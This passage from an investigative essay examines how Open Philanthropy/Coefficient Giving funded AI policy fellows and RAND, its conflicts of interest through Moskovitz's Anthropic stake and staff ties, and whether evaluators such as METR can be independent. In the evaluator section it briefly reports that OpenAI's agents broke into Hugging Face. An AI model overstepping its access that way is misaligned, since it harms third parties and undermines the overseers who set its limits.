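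The companies also had far more to spend on lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). That figure covers all their federal lobbying, not only AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in a year when Meta alone spent $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

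Open Philanthropy's grantees got licensing discussed in Congress, but Congress has not passed a licensing law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days of early access to new models. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing requirement, according to AIP's science policy newsletter, *FYI*.

### Who pays the people who help write laws?

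Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, objected to the fellowship itself, saying that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests or draft laws that could benefit their backers. In Horizon's case, he was referring to Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. Routing the money through Horizon looked to him like an attempt to hide its source. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a seemingly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

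Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, choose fellows' congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants. He also denied that the funder or its grantees were seeking financial gain.

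Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. This did not screen applicants for their beliefs, since someone can be interested in a risk and still think it small, but it would tend to attract people who took the risk seriously. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the sentence about shared interests.

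The first cohort was called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and the funder published every fellow's name and host, so Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence goes too far. Skaggs had a better case by 2023, because the fellowship by then carried Horizon's name, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

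The congressional offices mostly said that their fellows had little independent power:

- Heinrich's fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee's under its policy staff.
- Young's fellow had limited involvement in AI policy.
- The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee had since hired this person full-time.
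- Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.
- Rounds's office did not respond.

Bordelon documented money, placement and access. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI. He did not identify a bill that changed because of a fellow, but such changes would be hard to find because aides draft in private and members of Congress take the credit. That difficulty is an argument for Stretton's rule, which would bar the conflict in advance so that nobody has to prove its effects later.

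A strict version of the rule would also affect many other programmes. In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six Senate AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of their funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds each hosted one of the six as well as a Horizon fellow. Stretton called this a conflict of interest too. Zach Graves, who runs a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought outside fellowships were the least bad option if Congress won't pay for its own experts.

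TechCongress, which has placed nearly 100 fellows, now refuses corporate money and is wary of applicants who only want to work on AI. Horizon, by contrast, recruits specifically for AI and biotechnology. That makes its fellows more useful to an office writing an AI bill, but it also means they work on the subjects its main early funder cares about most.

### Biden's executive order

The clearest case of grantees affecting policy involves RAND's own staff. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. Cruz summarised the report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and added that the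 order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel the month before it was signed. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

Even on RAND's account, people at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded helped to shape a major federal policy. It is less clear how much the money contributed. Matheny and Alstott had worked together in the Biden White House before they joined RAND, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* noted, so they had little need of a grant to get a hearing there. RAND also receives more than half its funding from the federal government. The grants most likely gave well-connected people, who already agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks, more staff and time to work on them. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office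 in January 2025.

### Horizon's growth and its funders

Horizon has kept growing. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places in a 2027 cohort and a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Across all its programmes, Horizon had helped over 150 people move into technology policy in three years, by its own count at the end of 2025, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

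Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review from a group that advises donors, found that everyone who had finished Horizon's fellowship by then was still in policy or public service. Funding a fellow's salary for one year can therefore keep someone in government for much longer. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited some too.

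It is unclear how much Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings that list $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%, in a single 2023 grant. About 59% came through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that pass on a donor's money under the name of the institution that holds it. The couple's share could therefore be anywhere from two-fifths to nearly all. In 2024 the two largest grants, totaling $10.9 million, both came from such institutions. Horizon says it has many donors across the ideological spectrum, but these filings cannot confirm that.

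### Attacks from the right

The critics of 2023 mostly feared that Open Philanthropy was helping the leading AI companies. Conservatives have since used much of the same reporting to argue that its network holds American AI back. Cruz made both arguments in 2024, when he wrote that Biden's order would discourage innovation and protect established companies. His letter to RAND cites real grant records for Open Philanthropy's support, but it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced an inquiry in which Cruz also asked four agencies for lists of their outside-funded AI staff.

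In 2025 the Washington Examiner covered export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Its figures for Horizon's funding match the grant record and the tax filings. It also found that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying top chips. His office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The evidence for influence is again where a fellow was placed and when the bill was introduced. A source close to Horizon said that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls.

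A second investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used government records to trace how Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan helped design the chip controls. Buchanan joined under the 1970 law, but the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month, so Open Philanthropy's grants did not pay for his White House work. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his views. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

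The Trump administration's own attacks in September 2026 were broader. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that officials attacked effective altruism as a whole. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and his undersecretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". These officials objected to a set of beliefs, so grant records could not confirm or refute their objections. Nolan and Forlini interpret the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries are written into law.

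Conservative outlets have tried to link Coefficient Giving's money to AI policy. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks the testing group METR for its work with RAND and its chief executive's political opinions. But METR is a poor example of Coefficient Giving's reach because, by Habryka's account, it mostly avoided the funder's grants. Wang, writing in the conservative Stanford Review, claims that effective altruists coordinated a July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked the government to slow automated AI development. He cites a funding page showing that Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money, but the institute is connected to the letter through an adviser who also leads a group that supported it. Much of his remaining case relies on people's past jobs and political donations.

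Both sets of critics can be partly right, because AI companies have different interests. Chip controls cost Nvidia sales in China, but Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. A reporting rule like the one in Biden's order creates work for every large developer, but it may still suit those that can best afford to comply.

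## Do its ties to Anthropic create a conflict of interest?

Anthropic matters more in this dispute than other AI companies because Open Philanthropy's main donor invested in it and some senior Open Philanthropy staff went to work there. A conflict of interest exists when someone has a stake that could bias a judgement they are trusted to make, whether or not it does. These ties can therefore create a conflict even if Open Philanthropy denies bad motives, but they don't prove that any grant was biased.

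### The ties

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* documented most of the early ties in October 2023, and two career moves followed in 2025.

| Kind | Tie | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Moskovitz joined a $124M investment round in Anthropic | 2021 |
| Governance | Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors | In post in October 2023 |
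| Governance | Matheny, head of the grantee RAND, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission | September 2023 |
| Family | Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Married by October 2023 |
| Career | Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff | January 2025 |
| Career | Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic | November 2025 |

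Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board was the most direct governance tie. He helped decide which AI policy groups got money while serving as a director of a company their proposals would regulate. Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. A director with no financial interest would not profit personally, but still has a legal duty to the company. Muehlhauser has since left the board.

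Matheny's tie was less direct because he ran a grantee, not the funder. RAND's spokesperson said the seat had gone through a conflict review and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

Karnofsky's ties are older and more personal. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once roomed with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that the company hired him without announcing it. He went to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

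In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At Open Philanthropy, he had led the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI priorities. His team produced research, including reports on whether AI systems might seek power, so he had less opportunity than Muehlhauser to favour a company through grants. But moves like his create a conflict that is hard to disclose, because a grantmaker who might one day want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with it, perhaps years before applying.

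Open Philanthropy had similar personal ties to OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz ran. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board for four years. Both Amodeis worked at OpenAI until they left in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Levine stressed that the $30 million was a grant for safety work and "not an equity investment". Open Philanthropy gains nothing from that grant if OpenAI's value rises, whereas Moskovitz bought a share of Anthropic's future profits. He therefore has a financial interest in one of two close rivals, and his foundation funds research and journalism about both.

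### What Moskovitz's pledge fixes

Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address safety and security as powerful AI came to market. Levine said it was "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated Open Philanthropy, its donors or its grantees.

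If Moskovitz keeps his pledge, he won't get richer when Anthropic's shares rise, which is a good answer to the charge of private profiteering. Giving the shares to a foundation would make the pledge hard to break, because donors can't simply take such gifts back.

The pledge leaves a different conflict in place, because it moves the stake from Moskovitz's personal wealth to his grant budget. People who run a charity usually want it to have more money, and for good reasons, since a larger budget pays for more malaria nets and more safety research. Staff who would never favour a company to enrich themselves might still hesitate to fund work that could cost their own programmes hundreds of millions of dollars.

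The usual remedy is recusal, where a person with a tie takes no part in the decision. Neither Moskovitz nor Levine described such a rule in their replies to Politico. Recusal could work for a marriage or a board seat, because a colleague without the tie can take over the grant, but it can't address an investment that supports everyone's budget. Moskovitz and Tuna would also find it hard to step aside, since they are two of the foundation's three directors, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. They also hold two of the four seats on the board that oversees Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.

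### How large is the stake?

In September, Bass (2026), a critic calling for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, alleged on social media that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation. He wrote that the stock was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The public tax data cannot confirm this. The newest return on ProPublica covers the period ending in June 2024, before the one Bass describes, and lists the foundation's total assets as $7.9 billion. But Anthropic's valuation was $60 billion in January 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) put its market value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. That is a 29-fold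 rise in less than two years, so Bass's numbers, which imply a 15-fold rise by mid-2026, are plausible.

If Bass's starting figure is right, the stake's present value can be roughly estimated. At a valuation of $60 billion, $500 million would have bought 0.8% of Anthropic, a share that would now be worth about $14.6 billion. The true figure would be lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since then, and lower still if the foundation has sold any of its shares. Even half that amount would nearly match everything the foundation owned in June 2024. The stake is probably large enough to affect the grant budget, but outsiders can only estimate its value.

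### A grant budget tied to a share price

A made-up example shows why the size of the stake matters. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in one company's shares, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. If the shares fall by 80%, the endowment falls by 40%, to $6 billion, and yearly grants fall from $500 million to $300 million. If only a tenth of its money were in the company, the endowment would fall by 8% and yearly grants would fall to $460 million.

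The same foundation might consider a $1 million grant to a group campaigning for a strict AI law. Suppose the law would cut the company's share price by 20%, costing the foundation $1 billion. If the grant raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $10 million, ten times the grant. A foundation that believed the law would prevent a catastrophe should still make the grant. But it would have a financial reason to doubt the campaign's arguments, and might not notice this affecting its judgement.

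Most grants affect the share price far less than this one. A small research project on how language models work, for example, will hardly change the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion. The conflict is therefore weak for most technical grants and stronger for grants to people who might restrict Anthropic or damage its reputation, such as campaigners, investigative reporters and safety evaluators.

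The couple could also refill the endowment from their other wealth. According to ProPublica, the foundation received contributions of $1.9 billion in the year to June 2023 and $801 million in the following year. New contributions would offset some of the loss if Anthropic's shares fell, although a crash in AI stocks might also reduce the value of the other technology holdings from which the couple's fortune came.

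Selling the shares would solve the problem more directly, but it can be expensive. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and after FTX collapsed, the stake was sold in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers. That sale came before most of the rise in the shares' value. A charity that had sold then would have given up billions of dollars in future grants to protect its independence. Now that the shares trade publicly, a foundation should find it easier to sell gradually, and it could announce a schedule in advance. Until then, publishing a figure for its holding would at least let grantees and readers judge the conflict.

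### Can outside evaluators be independent?

Governments and the public rely partly on nonprofits to check AI companies' safety claims, and several of these nonprofits need charitable funding. One is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant may cover about one year of the $70 million over two years that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies.

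In the case of the OpenAI break-in, the bias could be the opposite of the one critics usually worry about. Redwood's funder has a reported interest in Anthropic, so a harsh finding about OpenAI might help the funder's investment by hurting a competitor. But a scandal at OpenAI might also lead to rules that hurt both companies. A sceptical reader could come up with a motive for almost any finding, which is one reason even honest evaluators benefit from avoiding such funding.

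METR has tried to do that. It told Transformer (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, 2026) that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. As worded, that rule would allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR. But METR says it has generally been stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

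Bass claims that METR is nevertheless "on Anthropic's payroll", because organisations that fund it depend on Good Ventures and therefore on Anthropic's shares. This overstates the connection, since Anthropic does not pay METR when a foundation's shares go up, and Habryka says that METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants. METR could still depend indirectly on Anthropic's shares if its other donors rely on the same fortune. A list of its largest donors and their holdings in AI companies would show how much that matters.

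The threats to METR's independence go beyond money. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argued that, under the standards for accountants, METR staff might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, since auditors should not have lived with or dated the people they audit.

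Gyges has identified a problem that donation rules can't solve, because METR's staff would still have friends at Anthropic even if METR refused all money connected with the company. But METR disclosed those friendships itself, and a strict ban on them would exclude many of the people who know enough to test the most advanced models. The comparison with accountants is also incomplete because accountants work under laws and professional bodies that can punish them. Evaluators have no such system, so their independence depends more on their own restraint and on the access companies choose to give them.

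### Anthropic's staff as the next donors

New donors could make evaluators less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but many of the richest potential donors own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that promise at $112 billion at the IPO price. Just 1% of that sum would exceed the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has arrived.

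Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to give. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company offered early employees three dollars for every dollar they donated and that about half its staff take part in donation matching. Anthropic plans to put a further 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $88 billion at the first day's closing value. It will own the fund outright and says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

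Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, saw that financial ties to Anthropic create a difficulty for evaluators. The revised policy recommends that bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review companies' safety claims. Transformer quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic shares could therefore seem to meet the standard even if most of its budget came from Anthropic shareholders.

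Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and has helped write Anthropic's rules on who may review the company. Some possible reviewers get money from Open Philanthropy. He no longer works there, and he publicly raised the donation problem himself, but an outsider would still have reason to want someone with fewer connections to decide what counts as independent.

Other evaluators and research groups have looser rules than METR. According to Transformer, Epoch AI accepts funding from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no conflict-of-interest policy on donations from those companies' employees. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He still expected Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges, and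 welcomed the idea of using the money to improve their own industry.

These donors could still make the field more varied. Thousands of employees acting separately might disagree about which projects to support, and some may care more about malaria or animals than about AI. They would add less variety if they all left their choices to Coefficient Giving or a similar adviser. If they do fund AI safety, a fall in Anthropic's shares could reduce their donations and Good Ventures' budget at the same time, so a grantee with ten such donors would still be exposed to that risk.

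The OpenAI Foundation, expected to be the second-largest AI safety funder in 2026, only partly reduces the conflict of interest because it owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson puts at about $130 billion. Its interests differ from those of Anthropic's shareholders when the two companies compete, but both groups would lose if a new law slowed the whole industry. Funders without large AI holdings would be especially valuable for campaigns, investigations and evaluations, where the conflict is strongest.

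*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement is now too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. The donations lend this argument some support, but the movement has not stayed loyal to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

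### Has the conflict affected grants?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, which would stop Anthropic's main business. A funder biased toward Anthropic would therefore be expected to reject the group.

An unbiased funder might also decline to support PauseAI US because it doubts that public protest works or thinks a pause is unrealistic. Good Ventures has also avoided controversial grants in areas unrelated to Anthropic, such as invertebrate welfare. Supporting Elmore's charge would require evidence that Coefficient Giving funds similar campaigns against other companies, or that its staff wanted to support PauseAI US but held back because of Anthropic. She identifies a motive but provides neither kind of evidence.

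Policy work offers some evidence against her claim. In 2023 Matheny, who led an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, urged Congress to adopt licensing, which Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed. Matheny did not become an Anthropic trustee until that September. A critic can answer that licensing might have helped Anthropic despite Clark's objection, but Matheny was not repeating the company's public position.

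The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Elmore signed it, as did the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022, so at least one past grantee was willing to attack Anthropic at a commercially sensitive moment. But a four-year-old grant gives Open Philanthropy little hold over the centre, and if the centre no longer relies on that money, its criticism is weak evidence of how current grantees behave.

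Geoffrey Irving's signature is stronger evidence. He signed as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which received a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving in the same year. The leader of one of Coefficient Giving's largest AI projects thus felt able to condemn the company in which Coefficient Giving's main donor had invested. A commitment that large would also make little sense if Coefficient Giving wanted to back only people friendly to Anthropic.

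However, Irving is unusually secure because he has a strong reputation and already has a large funding commitment. A small group waiting for its grant to be renewed has more to lose. A better test would compare grant renewals over the next few years between less prominent signatories funded by Coefficient Giving and similar grantees who did not sign.
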